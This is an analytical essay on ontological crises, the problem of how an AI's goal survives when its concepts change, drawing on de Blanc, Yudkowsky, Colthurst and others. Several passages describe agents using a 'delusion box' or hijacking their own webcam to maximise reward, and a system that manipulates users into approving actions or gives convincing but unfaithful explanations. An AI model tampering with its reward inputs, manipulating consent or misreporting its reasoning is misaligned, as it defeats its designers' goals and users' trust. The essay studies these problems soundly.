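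The objection is right, and it helps show that only agents like de Blanc's can have a crisis, because their beliefs can move to a new ontology while their goal is still stated in the old one. An agent whose beliefs can't move avoids the crisis, but its designers still don't get what they wanted. A reward model that developers stop updating is roughly similar. It keeps scoring answers using the concepts it learned from people's comparisons, whatever the language model has learned since.

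### Goals defined over sensory inputs

All four failures arise because the goal refers to things in the agent's model of the world, and that model can change. A goal stated entirely in terms of the agent's inputs seems safer, because it would stay well defined whatever the agent came to believe. A webcam, for example, sends the same kind of data whether the world consists of atoms or quantum fields. AIXI has a goal of this kind, which is to maximise the numbers arriving in its reward channel.

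De Blanc rejects this solution because people build agents to change the world, and a reward signal is only a proxy for those changes. The signal also comes from a system outside the utility function, and the agent may try to manipulate that system. Yudkowsky points out that asking for pictures of diamonds instead of a reward would not help, because the agent could take control of its own webcam and show itself such pictures.

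Ring and Orseau formalized this objection, and *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) recounts their argument. They imagine a "delusion box", a function $d$ that changes observations before they reach the agent. The environment sends $o_e$ and the agent receives $o = d(o_e)$. With the box, the agent can give itself the maximum reward of 1 at every step. Without it, the agent earns less than 1 on average. The agent may at first doubt that such a box exists, but it can explore until it is as close to certain as it likes. Suppose the agent earns 0.9 by working without the box and 0 by looking for a box that doesn't exist. Using the box then has the higher expected reward once the agent thinks the box is more than 90% likely to exist. Choosing the box is not a mistake, because the agent's goal is to maximize reward and the box does that.

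An input-based goal would still face the ontology problem even if it used a more sophisticated function of the inputs. To count the diamonds that are really there, the function would have to infer what the world is like from everything the agent has ever observed, and detect any tampering with the webcam. It would therefore need to contain a model of the world and a way of finding diamonds in it. The inference is hard enough by itself. A technical report by Nate Soares, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute announced in *New report* (2015), discusses attempts merely to formalise how an agent could infer, from sensory data, a universe that contains the agent itself.

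Inputs can change too. De Blanc's method assumes that the agent's sensors stay the same, and he leaves open what should happen when someone replaces them. Goals defined over inputs avoid the ontological crisis only by leaving out most of what people wanted from the agent. *Model-based Utility Functions* proposes defining utility over the agent's model of its environment instead, which brings the problem back.

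### Why new physics is not needed

The examples so far depend on a change in the physical account of what the world is made of, which is rare. Yudkowsky expects the problem to appear much earlier, when an agent finds a more efficient way of representing what it already knows. In the tutorial's hypothetical example, programmers show a system graphite, carbon tubes and a diamond through its webcam, and watch which parts of its model respond. They think they have found "carbon". The system then reorganises its model to save computation, and they have to start again, even though nothing in the outside world has changed and the system has discovered nothing about carbon.

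AIXI could simulate every atom, but a real agent has too little computing power to do so. It would think about wings when designing an aircraft and about atoms when doing chemistry, and it would keep revising which details to track. Suppose it stores each stone as a list of atoms, then finds that it can predict almost as well by recording only each stone's size, hardness and transparency. Once it switches, a utility function that counts type-6 objects returns zero. If the programmers attach the goal to hard, transparent stones instead, the agent may start making cubic zirconia, which looks much like diamond but contains no carbon.

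Yudkowsky gives no data for this expectation, but it is plausible, because any agent with limited computing power constantly benefits from a representation that takes less computation. In a 2022 interview on the podcast AXRP (episode 18), Armstrong suggests thinking of an increase in capability as a change, and presumably an improvement, in the agent's model of the world. If so, developers can't put the problem off until a system has become more capable, because the changes that make it more capable can also disconnect its goal from its model of the world.

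A reader commenting on the Arbital entry objects that the whole difficulty comes from the diamond example, which leads people to write down a model of the world by hand and point to the diamonds in it. The commenter argues that nobody would specify a real system's values that way. On this view, the system would learn what a word refers to from its perceptions, and whatever mechanism taught it the word could adjust the meaning as its beliefs changed. The commenter still grants that there is some real problem in getting agents to care about things in the world.

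This describes language models better than the diamond maximizer does. Nobody specifies where a language model represents "harm", and further training can change the concept and the use of the word together. A value word is therefore less likely to end up referring to nothing, and the system is less likely to keep an ontology it should have given up. This helps much less when a term splits or its extension moves, because the process that adjusts the meaning also settles the borderline cases. It could carry "consent" smoothly over into a new set of concepts and, in doing so, settle whether a sedated patient's tick counts, without anyone at the hospital having considered the question.

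## Can a formula translate the goal into the new concepts?

It would help to know in advance how a system's new concepts will apply to borderline cases, and de Blanc proposes a way to calculate this. Programmers would write a utility function for one ontology that they understand. Before switching the agent on, they would use a formula to extend that function to every other ontology the agent might come to believe. He calls his formula ad hoc and hopes it will lead to better ones.

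### How de Blanc's method works

The method applies to models with a finite number of hidden states. For each action $x$, column $j$ of a transition matrix $T^x$ gives the probability of moving from state $j$ to each state. An output matrix $A$ gives the probability of each observation in each state. The subscripts 0 and 1 mark the old and new models.

The translation is a map $\phi$ from new states to old ones. It is stochastic, so it can describe a new state as a mixture, say 70% one old state and 30% another. The value of a new state $y$ is the average of the old values, weighted by the mixture:

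$$U'(y) = \sum_{s}\phi(s\mid y)\,U(s).$$

De Blanc writes this as $U\circ\phi$. He wants $\phi$ to depend only on the structure of the two models, not on the names of their states. If the models have the same structure, $\phi$ should match their states one to one, and if their structures are nearly the same, the match should be close to one to one.

To find such a map, de Blanc borrows *bisimulation* from computer science. Two models bisimulate each other if each can be used to make the other's predictions. He starts from a state in the new model, translates it into the old model, uses the old model to predict the effect of an action, and translates the prediction back. The result should match the new model's direct prediction. Translating back requires a second map, which he calls $\phi^{-1}$, although it can't be an exact inverse when the models have different numbers of states.

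In practice the predictions will only roughly agree, so he needs a measure of the error. He uses the *Kullback-Leibler divergence*, which measures how badly one set of probabilities $Q$ does as a substitute for the true probabilities $P$:

$$D(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_i P_i \ln\frac{P_i}{Q_i}.$$

The divergence is zero if the two are identical. If an outcome is certain and $Q$ gives it a probability of one half, the divergence is about 0.69, and if $Q$ rules the outcome out, it is infinite. For two matrices, de Blanc adds up the divergences of their columns. He then looks for the $\phi$ and $\phi^{-1}$ that minimise

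$$\sum_{x} D(T_1^x\,\|\,\phi^{-1}T_0^x\phi) + D(A_1\,\|\,A_0\phi) + \sum_{x} D(T_0^x\,\|\,\phi\, T_1^x\phi^{-1}) + D(A_0\,\|\,A_1\phi^{-1}).$$

The first two terms test whether the old model can replace the new one, and the last two test the reverse. (The terms for observations follow his description in words. His printed formula has an extra matrix in each of them, and the dimensions don't fit.)

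In an early forum discussion, *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents’ Value Systems by Peter de Blanc*, one reader asked why de Blanc had chosen this measure, which changes if $P$ and $Q$ swap places. De Blanc specifies that the models' own matrices count as the true ones, but he doesn't defend the choice. The choice affects values because the measure penalises a translation far more for confidently predicting the wrong outcome than for spreading probability over several outcomes. The method therefore tends to favour mixtures of old states, which produce mixtures of old values.

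### Two goals in the same corridor

De Blanc tests the method on his corridor. The agent now discovers that the corridor has five locations instead of four. It can move left or right, and it stays where it is if it walks into an end wall. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. The table gives the best $\phi$ that his program found in ten runs. Each row describes one of the five new locations as a mixture of the four old ones.

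| | Old location 1 | Old location 2 | Old location 3 | Old location 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New location 1 (left end) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| New location 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| New location 3 (middle) | 0 | 0.503 | 0.496 | 0 |
| New location 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| New location 5 (right end) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | The ends match the old ends, new location 2 matches old location 2, and new location 4 matches old location 3. The new middle location is about half old location 2 and half old location 3.

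The goal of standing at the right end gives the old locations the values 0, 0, 0, 1. Averaging these values with the weights in each row gives the new locations the values 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, so the agent should still stand at the right end. Hardly anyone would disagree, but this goal was easy to translate. In both models the agent sees something at the right end that it sees nowhere else, so matching the observations is enough to match the right ends.

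Old location 2 looks just like old location 3. Suppose the goal had been to stand there, with the values 0, 1, 0, 0. The same averaging gives

$$U' = (0,\ 1,\ 0.503,\ 0,\ 0).$$

Being in the middle is now worth about half as much as reaching the goal. The half comes from how well old location 2 can substitute for the middle when predicting movements. It doesn't come from uncertainty about the agent's location, since the agent may know for certain that it is in the middle.

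The formula's answer fits none of three goals the designers might have had. In the old corridor, location 2 was both one step from the left end and two steps from the right end. In the new one, location 2 is one step from the left end and location 3 is two steps from the right end. Designers who cared about the distance to the left end would want the values 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, and those who cared about the distance to the right end would want 0, 0, 1, 0, 0. If they cared about a particular stretch of floor, the second quarter of the corridor, then a value of 0.5 for the middle location would make sense, because half of it lies in that quarter, but new location 2 should have the value 0.75, because only three quarters of it does.

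The half also changes what the agent does. An agent in this corridor has to move at every step and can stay put only by walking into an end wall, so the best it could do in the old model was to be in location 2 every other step. It could spend the steps between in either location 1 or location 3. Under the translated goal, alternating between locations 2 and 3 earns an average of 0.75 per step, while alternating between 1 and 2 earns 0.5, so the agent now prefers location 3 to location 1, although its designers had left that choice open.

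De Blanc observes that translating into the other model and back nearly recovers the original state, which is true of the ends but not of the middle. An agent in the new middle location that translates its position into the old model and back has only a 28% chance of getting the middle again, and a higher chance of getting either neighbour. Translation also makes predictions less accurate. A step left from the middle certainly leads to new location 2, but an agent predicting by way of the old model gives that outcome a probability of about 35% and the left end 51%.

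The program also found several local optima, which are different translations that no small change would improve. Each could assign different values to the new states. With four and five locations, ten runs may be enough to find a good translation. De Blanc says the method is not computationally tractable for large ontologies, so an agent with a large model would have to accept some local optimum, and its values would depend partly on where the search started.

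### The staircase objection

Colthurst (2013) raises two objections to the method. The smaller one is that the agent shouldn't need to construct $\phi$, because the evidence for a new ontology usually suggests how it relates to the old one. Special relativity, for instance, introduced both a speed limit and a rule for combining velocities under it. This objection fits physics, where scientists write down both theories, but it is less convincing for a network that changes its concepts during training, since nothing in the process has to produce a statement of how the new concepts relate to the old.

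Colthurst's main objection is that $U\circ\phi$ may be the wrong utility function even if $\phi$ is right. Suppose an agent believes that it lives on a line with ten positions, numbered 0 to 9, and position $x$ has value $x$. It then discovers that there are 100 positions, numbered 0 to 99, ten for each old one. The natural map $\phi$ divides by ten and rounds down, so the new utility function is a staircase. The agent gains nothing by walking from 80 to 89, then gains a whole point by moving to 90. At 90 it has no reason to go further, although its goal was to get to the end of the line. Colthurst would prefer a function that rises steadily, such as $U'(x) = x/10$.

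To get one, he proposes starting from a prior over utility functions, which says how plausible each one is as a goal before the agent considers the old values. The agent then picks the most plausible function that respects the old values, in the sense that the new positions making up an old one must have its value on average:

$$\operatorname{average}\{\,U'(y) : \phi(y) = x\,\} = U(x).$$

His own example narrowly fails this test. Over the positions 20 to 29, $x/10$ averages 2.45 instead of 2, and the average is too high by the same amount everywhere else. Subtracting 0.45 from every value would satisfy the constraint exactly without changing which position the agent prefers, so the error is harmless.

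A reader replied that de Blanc's $\phi$ is stochastic, so $U\circ\phi$ need not jump. In the corridor this is correct. If the old locations have the values 0, 1, 2 and 3, de Blanc's $\phi$ gives the new ones 0, 1, 1.495, 2 and 3. The slope is still uneven, because the middle steps are about half the size of those at the ends. An even slope would give 0, 0.75, 1.5, 2.25 and 3. The method can produce smooth values, but only as a by-product of matching the predictions, since de Blanc computes $\phi$ without using the goal. It is also unclear how his formula would handle Colthurst's line, where ten steps in the new model cover the distance of one in the old. The formula compares the models one step at a time, and de Blanc lists time steps of different sizes among the problems he hasn't solved.

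Stochastic maps have another limitation that the exchange doesn't mention. $U'(y)$ is an average of old values, so it can't be higher than the best of them or lower than the worst. If the new ontology reveals a kind of harm worse than anything the designers had thought of, the translated goal can't rate it below the worst old value. Colthurst's constraint is looser. His line, $x/10 - 0.45$, runs from $-0.45$ to $9.45$, slightly beyond the old range at both ends.

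But his method needs a prior, and he admits that calling its contents "meta-preferences" does not explain how to construct them. He suggests favouring utility functions that are simple to compute, respect symmetries in the agent's world, and are smooth, so that states one action apart have similar values. Simplicity and smoothness can conflict even on his line. The simplest function that fits is linear. But if smoothness means minimising the squared differences between neighbours, the best function flattens out towards both ends, because the constraint fixes only the averages.

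Colthurst warns that mathematics alone can't settle every case. He imagines a robot that is risk-averse about some resource, so it prefers a guaranteed amount to an even chance of twice as much. If the robot discovers a second resource, its old utility function doesn't determine whether it should be risk-averse about that one too. There is no predetermined right answer, so the designer has to supply one. This seems right, and it makes his proposal less a formula for translating the goal than a formula in which designers can specify more of their values.

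### What later methods need to know first

Later researchers have developed much better mathematics for comparing models, but most of it assumes that someone has already stated the goal in both. In reinforcement learning, "bisimulation" has a stricter meaning than de Blanc's. As *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (2026) explains, two states count as bisimilar only if they earn the same immediate reward and lead to states that are themselves bisimilar. The corresponding distance between states $s$ and $s'$ is

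$$d(s,s') = |R(s)-R(s')| + \gamma\, W_d(P_s, P_{s'}),$$

where $R$ is the reward, $P_s$ gives the probabilities of the next states, $W_d$ measures how far apart two such sets of probabilities are, and $\gamma$ reduces the weight of the future. Tao, Xu and You (2025), in *A Theoretical Analysis of State Similarity Between Markov Decision Processes*, extend this distance to states in two different models. They use it to bound how much an agent can lose by carrying over a policy, a rule for choosing actions. An agent in an ontological crisis can't calculate the distance, because it doesn't yet know the rewards in the new model. De Blanc's version of bisimulation leaves rewards out, which makes it usable in a crisis but also means that it ignores what the agent cares about.

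Work on *causal abstraction* relates detailed causal models to simpler ones. Xia and Bareinboim (2025), in *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations*, point out that most existing definitions break down if two detailed actions have different effects but the same description in the simple model. For example, a hospital system might get the consent box ticked by explaining the procedure or by asking a sedated patient. If its older, simpler model described both as "obtaining consent", the question of what obtaining consent does would have no single answer. Xia and Bareinboim define a more general kind of abstraction that still works in such cases. Researchers can use it to translate questions about causes and effects, which helps predict what each way of getting a tick leads to, but it doesn't settle which of them a rule requiring consent was meant to allow.

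*Property-driven Causal Abstractions for Markov Decision Processes* (2026) simplifies a model according to the property that someone wants to check. It says that no automated method can be expected to work for every model "independent of property and structure". The same should hold for translating goals, because the goal determines which differences between two models a translation can safely ignore. But de Blanc's formula uses the same $\phi$ for every goal.

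Economists and decision theorists have studied the related problem of how people should revise their beliefs when they become aware of new possibilities. *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) distinguishes *refinement*, in which someone learns to tell apart cases that used to look the same, from *expansion*, in which new cases appear. Colthurst's longer line is a refinement, and his second resource is closer to an expansion. His averaging constraint doesn't apply to an expansion, because the new cases have no old value to average to. One influential principle, *reverse Bayesianism*, requires the relative probabilities of the old possibilities to stay the same as awareness grows, but it doesn't constrain values.

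One can get the values themselves by asking the person who holds them. *Reasoning about the Value of Decision-Model Refinement* (2013) considers someone planning a party who splits "Rain" into "Downpour" and "Drizzle". The analysis assumes the probabilities of both are known, but the person has to assess how good or bad each would be for the party.

London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, show when this is worth the trouble. They consider an option $A$ that an agent could split into two more specific versions with values $u_1$ and $u_2$. If $q$ is the probability of the first version given $A$, they require

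$$U_0(A) = \mathbb{E}\,[\,q\,u_1 + (1-q)\,u_2\,].$$

This resembles Colthurst's constraint, but it applies only to what the agent expects before thinking. Afterwards, the agent may find that both versions are better or worse than it had assumed, which seems more realistic than forcing the new values to average out to the old one. London and Mohseni prove that if the agent thinks the two versions might differ in value, and thinking uses no resources, it does better on average by refining first. Suppose an option worth 5 turns out to cover two equally likely versions worth 8 and 2. Choosing without refining is worth 5 on average, but after refining, the agent can pick the version worth 8. The theorem gives a system a reason to stop and examine a goal when its concepts become finer. It assumes that the agent can find out $u_1$ and $u_2$, which an agent acting for other people would have to learn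 from those people.

Some systems infer a goal in the ontology they have learned instead of translating one into it. *OPINE-World* (2026) describes an agent for ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive games. The agent works out what kinds of objects a game contains, how they behave and what the goal might be, and keeps several candidate goals open while it explores. Winning a game confirms a guess about its goal, but evidence about human values has to come from people's judgments, which are limited by their own concepts and mistakes.

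Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, analyse how much such judgments can reveal. They describe a person's ontology as a list of features and assume that the person values a course of events $\xi$ by adding up the features it contains, written $\lambda(\xi)$, each with its own weight in a list $R$. A machine describes the same events by other features, $\hat\lambda(\xi)$. If some matrix $\Psi$ turns the machine's features into the person's, then

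$$\langle \lambda(\xi), R\rangle = \langle \Psi\hat\lambda(\xi), R\rangle = \langle \hat\lambda(\xi), \Psi^{\top}R\rangle,$$

so the list $\Psi^{\top}R$ states the person's values in the machine's features. Like $U\circ\phi$, it evaluates a new description by translating it into the old one. The advantage is that nobody has to find $\Psi$. If it exists, developers can fit weights on the machine's features directly to people's judgments, provided they also model what people believed about the events they were judging.

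The judgments may still not determine the values. In one of Lang and Forré's examples, an evaluator rates pieces of code and misses the one security flaw among them. The ratings are compatible with any weight on security flaws, including a positive weight, which would reward them. Adding a piece of code in which the evaluator does notice a flaw determines the weight, even if the evaluator still misses the first one.

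An assumption about the form of the values can also remove the ambiguity. In another example, a robot hand and a button are in a grid of four squares, and the evaluator watches from below and can't tell the upper squares from the lower ones. The evaluator's feedback can't rule out a reward that favours pressing in one arrangement over pressing in its mirror image. If developers assume that only pressing counts and that the orientation of the scene doesn't matter, just one reward fits the feedback. The assumption about orientation is the kind of symmetry that Colthurst wanted among the meta-preferences.

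These results are purely theoretical and depend on strong assumptions. Lang and Forré cite evidence that language models represent many human concepts in a form that a matrix could extract, but their results require an exact translation of everything people care about, and they assume that sufficiently capable models will allow one. Even an exact translation gives no value to distinctions that only the machine makes, because $\Psi$ discards them. If the hospital's system learned to distinguish two states of sedation that the staff had never separated, the translated goal would treat them alike, even if the staff would want them treated differently once they knew about the distinction.

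## What should a value mean once its concept has split or dissolved?

When a system learns a distinction that its old ontology lacked, it has to value the cases on each side. De Blanc's formula gives unfamiliar states an average of old values, and a translation like Lang and Forré's assigns both sides the same value. Both methods give the system values to act on that don't depend on what the designers would want if they knew about the distinction.

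### How rebinding settles moral questions

Yudkowsky's simplest example is carbon-14. After an agent that wants diamonds redefines "carbon" as nuclei with six protons, it finds that most have six neutrons but a few, carbon-14, have eight. Carbon-14 forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon, so a chemist would call a crystal of it diamond. But it is radioactive and slowly decays into nitrogen, so someone who wanted diamonds because they last might not want these. The goal gives no reason to count them as diamonds or to exclude them, because whoever wrote it did not know there was more than one kind of carbon. Learning more physics would not settle the question, since the agent may already know everything about both nuclei.

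The same problem arises with chimpanzees, where more is at stake. People usually apply "person" to whole human beings, and most cases are easy. But a system might start to describe minds by their parts, such as brain regions and abilities like planning, empathy and language. Yudkowsky assumes for the sake of argument that we know chimpanzees can plan and have empathy, but have a smaller frontal cortex than ours and lack recursive language. Any definition of "person" in terms of these parts will imply whether chimpanzees count as persons, so a programmer who writes one is deciding how much the system should care about them, even if the programmer thinks of it as a technical update.

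Yudkowsky suggests separating the formal part of the problem from the moral part. A program could attach "carbon" to carbon-12, which nobody disputes, and then find the edge cases and ask about them. One way to make this precise is to list the extensions $E_1, \dots, E_m$ that the old word could reasonably have in the new ontology, and then compute

$$\text{core} = \bigcap_j E_j, \qquad \text{disputed} = \bigcup_j E_j \setminus \bigcap_j E_j.$$

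The system can act on the core without asking anyone. For the disputed cases, Yudkowsky would rather the system ask the programmers than optimise for a probabilistic mix of the candidate meanings, especially when the candidates recommend different strategies. A mix can match none of the goals the designers might have had, as it did in de Blanc's corridor.

This procedure is only as good as its list of candidate meanings. If every candidate counts a ticked box as consent, the sedated patient's tick falls in the core, and the hospital's system does not ask anyone about it.

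### Rescuing the utility function

In Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function*, Yudkowsky proposes that if X turns out to be made of Y, people should by default feel about Y as they felt about X. A new theory of what things are made of should leave ordinary moral judgments in place unless there is a particular reason to change them, just as astronomers who put the Sun at the centre still had to account for sunrises.

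In Yudkowsky's example, people value warmth for its own sake, and want the world to be warm as well as to feel warm. Scientists then discover that heat is the disordered motion of particles. Imagining moving particles produces no feeling of warmth, and some people despair, concluding that heat doesn't exist. Yudkowsky replies that physics shows only that heat is not a basic ingredient of the universe, and that the despairing people have themselves added the claim that only basic ingredients can be valuable. Warm water is still warm, and its warmth consists of the motion of its particles. If thinking about fast particles still doesn't evoke warmth, people can make a habit of imagining warmth whenever they think about them.

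The Arbital entry then compares three agents. A confused agent values warmth, has just learned about particles, and knows that its views do not fit together. An indifferent agent has erased all its feelings about warmth. A rescuing agent values particle motion as people used to value warmth. The indifferent and rescuing agents are both reflectively consistent (neither wants to change its own values), and neither could persuade the other to change. So the confused agent's wish for consistency gives it no reason to become one rather than the other.

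Yudkowsky therefore doesn't claim to prove his principle. He appeals to the intuitions of someone who is still confused, and suggests that it isn't very sensible to end up with a utility function that is zero everywhere. He also admits that the principle is in a sense circular, because it is a claim that people *should* rescue their concepts, and "should" is one of the concepts that may need rescuing. He replies that the loop is self-consistent, since someone who has rescued "should" will still think it was right to do so. But the indifferent agent is self-consistent too, so the principle has to rest on the intuitive appeal alone.

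The appeal is a strong argument against giving up on everything, but it helps much less in choosing between rescues. Yudkowsky himself asks what would happen if people had valued the heat of chilli peppers and the heat of a fireplace as one thing. By default both would keep their value, but learning how different they are might lead people to feel differently about one of them, and he doesn't say when it should. *Ontological Crises* (2018) criticizes descriptions of these crises for usually picking examples where it is fairly obvious how people would want to resolve them, and heat is certainly one of those examples.

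Yudkowsky's test is to ask what you would think if you had always known the truth and nobody had told you to panic about it. This gives a clear answer for heat, but for consent the answer could depend on who brought you up. Someone raised by lawyers who rely on signatures might define consent differently from someone raised by doctors who check that patients have understood.

### Keeping the feeling and dropping the theory

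An old value can also include a mistake. Suppose people had believed that heat was a fluid called caloric, and had decided that this fluid was what made heat good. Rescuing that value literally would mean valuing whatever in the new physics most resembled caloric, perhaps electricity. The Arbital entry recommends going back to the feelings about warmth that came before the theory and attaching those to particle motion. Yudkowsky treats religious morality the same way. Someone who believed that goodness is whatever God wants, and who then loses her faith, could despair, find and obey the nearest thing to a God, or return to the moral feelings she had before she adopted the theory. He thinks all three responses are consistent but expects a confused person to find the last the most attractive.

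Going back makes most sense when a theory rests on a factual error, but many moral theories don't. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, Alice believes that property should change hands only by consent. She based this view on a sense of ownership and true facts about the East German economy. Then she realises that property is made of atoms, and that even her body constantly exchanges atoms with the air. Yudkowsky leaves open whether she should restate her theory in terms of atoms, which she could do with little trouble, or start again from her feelings about ownership.

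People are bad at constructing moral theories, and a system that preserved all their theories might preserve a great deal of incoherence and cruelty. But babies aren't born believing that all sapient beings should have rights, and Yudkowsky notes that Christian theology seems to have been historically important in the growth of opposition to slavery. Someone who rejected the theology and every conclusion people had reached through it would reject that opposition too. Yudkowsky considers letting one person look at where each procedure leads and reject a horrifying result, but he objects that the ancient Greeks might have been horrified by a future in which people thought little of a glorious death in battle.

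Going back to the feeling is harder for a machine than for a person. The rule in AIXI-atomic that counts type-6 objects resembles the theory of caloric, and only the programmers have the wish behind it, so the agent has no intuition to return to. A language model has more to go on because it has learned from many human reactions to particular cases, but most of those reactions predate the new distinction. A machine may also find a bad choice harder to undo. Yudkowsky thinks it may be lucky that people can't rewrite their own minds, because someone who has talked himself into indifference still has the old feelings and can snap out of it. An agent that could delete those feelings couldn't recover that way.

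### Ontological crises in humans

Wei Dai's *ontological crisis in humans* (2012) gives a reason to doubt that rescue is easy, even though people have learned a lot of physics without losing their values. Wei Dai imagines a robot that collects spare change around a house. A prankster replaces its model of household objects with one based on particle physics. The robot's utility function takes a list of objects with shapes and colours, so it can't process the new input and crashes the program.

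On this account, people have avoided the robot's fate by never replacing their everyday model with the new one. The everyday model contains a self, other people and dumb matter, all of them basic. In it, pain is a label attached to a person, and people's values take these labels as inputs. When people learn physics, they keep this model and use physics for particular predictions, so they have never had to decide which movements of particles constitute pain. Wei Dai calls this clever but doubts that it would still work if people made vast numbers of copies of themselves or merged into group minds. If the account is right, the fact that people still enjoy summer after learning about molecules is weak evidence for Yudkowsky's principle, because their values never had to be carried over to a new model.

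The wiki of LessWrong, the forum where Wei Dai's essay appeared, gives loss of faith as a clear human example of an ontological crisis. Wei Dai thinks it is a mild one at most, because a world without gods is the old ontology with the number of gods set to zero. A reader's comment suggests that this could still change a great deal. If a believer ranks God's displeasure above every other bad thing, she will choose whichever action is even slightly less likely to cause it. After she loses her faith, she has to make every choice based on her concern about other harms, which hardly ever settled a choice before.

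Wei Dai then asks whether any principled translation exists. Evolution put together our models of the world from whatever worked, so perhaps no scheme for translating our values is principled enough to satisfy people who dislike moral arbitrariness. Another reader replied that the problem has too many solutions. If the only requirement is that the robot still collects change in the surroundings it was built for, a huge number of new goals would meet it. Both could be right, since people who dislike arbitrariness would object to having many equally good translations and no principle for choosing among them.

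One commenter proposed a translation that needs no such principle. Let $m$ be the process by which the world $w$ produces the agent's old map, and let $U$ be the value it gives to a map. Then

$$U'(w) = U(m(w))$$

gives a value to the world itself, whatever the world consists of. The robot would work out how the particles would have looked to it before the prank, and judge the result as it always had. That would stop the crash, at least for worlds in which the old process still produces a sensible map. But it also keeps every grouping in the old map. If the hospital's old system recorded any ticked box as consent, $U'$ does the same for the sedated patient, because the distinction between ticking and agreeing is lost in $m$.

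### Words that keep their reference

A theory of meaning might show what the old word referred to all along, and so make a moral decision unnecessary. In the 1970s, the philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam argued that words like "gold" and "water" refer to kinds of stuff, not to whatever fits a speaker's description. Putnam imagined Twin Earth, where the lakes contain a liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition. He held that "water", as people on Earth used it, did not refer to that liquid even in 1750, when nobody could have told the difference. On this view, the word applies to whatever shares the underlying nature of the samples people call water, so its reference can stay the same while theories about water change completely.

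This view supports Yudkowsky's treatment of heat, which was one of Kripke's own examples. It also suggests that the diamond agent should find out what the programmers' samples of carbon have in common. But all the atoms in those samples have six protons, and nearly all have six neutrons, so pointing at the samples doesn't show which similarity the programmers cared about.

Some moral realists, including David Brink, Richard Boyd and Peter Railton, treat moral words in a similar way. On Boyd's version, a moral word refers to whatever natural properties causally regulate people's use of it. Horgan and Timmons (1996), in *From Moral Realism to Moral Relativism in One Easy Step*, argue that such views lead to relativism. Their best-known objection is a thought experiment called Moral Twin Earth, whose inhabitants use "right" and "wrong" to guide and criticise actions, much as we do. Suppose that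 facts about total happiness regulate our usage, while facts about duties regulate theirs. Boyd's theory then implies that the two groups are talking about different properties. If we call an act wrong and they call it right, both groups can be correct and don't really disagree, although most people feel that they do.

*A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth* sums up the objection that causal theories are plausible for names and natural kinds, but not for moral terms. *Biting the Bullet on Moral Twin Earth* (2014) reports that several critics advise realists to accept that the two groups don't disagree.

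The hospital case is a small version of Moral Twin Earth. Ticked boxes regulate the system's use of "consent", so on a causal theory its word refers to ticked boxes. Its report that the sedated patient consented is then true in its own language. The staff could accept that they and the system only mean different things by the word, but they would still have to decide which meaning should control access to the records, and a theory of reference can't settle that.

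### When the old word has no answer

There may also be no fact about what the old word was supposed to cover. Friedrich Waismann argued in 1945 that most empirical concepts have limits only in the directions people have thought about. If something that looked and behaved like a cat grew to a gigantic size, our current use of "cat" would not settle whether it was one. He called this *open texture* and distinguished it from vagueness because more precise rules can reduce vagueness but can't cover every possibility.

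In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart applied the idea to rules. Suppose a rule bans vehicles from a park, and a child brings an electric toy car. Hart argued that the aim behind such a rule is incomplete until the case comes up. The rule-makers had weighed peace and quiet against ordinary traffic, but not against children's enjoyment of toy cars. When they decide whether to allow the toy car, they make their aim more definite and also settle what "vehicle" means in this rule.

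If Hart is right, research into the original intention cannot answer some questions, because nobody had a relevant intention. This matters for Claude's constitution, in which Anthropic lets ethical terms mean whatever they normally mean. Ordinary usage can guide a model in cases that people have already met, but it may not provide an answer in new ones.

People can also change a concept on purpose, which philosophers call *conceptual engineering*. One worry is that someone who changes what "consent" covers has merely changed the subject. Herman Cappelen argues in *Fixing Language* (2018) that a topic can stay the same through some change in what a word covers. Countries that extended marriage to same-sex couples, for example, didn't stop legislating about marriage. But he is pessimistic about our ability to control such changes, because meanings depend on many things that nobody fully knows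 or governs. Developers who write a definition for their own system have more control, but once they train a network on it, they control only indirectly what the network's concept covers.

### Does a fixed specification have to fail?

Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, thinks that splitting concepts are a reason to give up on fixed specifications for highly autonomous systems, though he allows that such specifications are often adequate for bounded, supervised tools. He argues that facts about what people choose do not settle what they ought to choose, that some values have no common measure, and that a powerful system changes what value words mean by changing the world it operates in.

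Spizzirri gives two examples. In the first, developers train a system to be transparent, meaning that it should explain its reasoning clearly. The system becomes able to give clear and convincing explanations that don't reflect how it reached its answers, so "transparency" splits into clear explanation and faithful explanation. In the second, a system must get users' explicit approval before it takes consequential actions. It builds an emotional rapport with them because trusting users are easier to assist, and they approve things they would otherwise have refused. "Consent" splits into explicit approval and a choice free of manipulation. Spizzirri says the original specification can't separate the two meanings in either case because the distinction didn't exist when the developers wrote it. He adds that new preference data wouldn't help, because people would express their preferences in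 the old vocabulary.

These distinctions are probably not new. People have long known that a convincing account of someone's reasons may not give the real ones. For centuries, English courts have set aside gifts and contracts that one person got by exploiting another's trust, which lawyers call undue influence, even if the victim signed willingly. The developers in the examples could therefore have used concepts they already had. Their specifications still fail, but the cause is an omission, which is easier to repair than a missing concept.

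The claim about preference data is too strong even for a distinction that really is new. Suppose a reward model scores explanations by

$$r = a\,c + b\,f,$$

where $c$ measures clarity and $f$ measures faithfulness. If every clear explanation in the old data was also faithful, then $f = c$ throughout, the score reduces to $(a+b)\,c$, and the data determine only the sum of the two weights. A reward model that ignores faithfulness altogether fits as well as one that cares about nothing else. Now developers show people a clear but unfaithful explanation next to a clumsy but faithful one, together with evidence of how the system reached its answer. Their choices begin to determine $a$ and $b$ separately. They don't need a new word for this, because they are choosing between examples, but they do need to be able to see the difference. Lang and Forré's example of the overlooked security flaw has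 the same structure.

So people can label new cases once someone shows them the distinction. Someone must first find the distinction, and there must be a way to tell which explanations are faithful. The reward model must also have a feature that tracks $f$, or it will fit the new choices using other features. These requirements are difficult, but they concern information, and new data can meet them.

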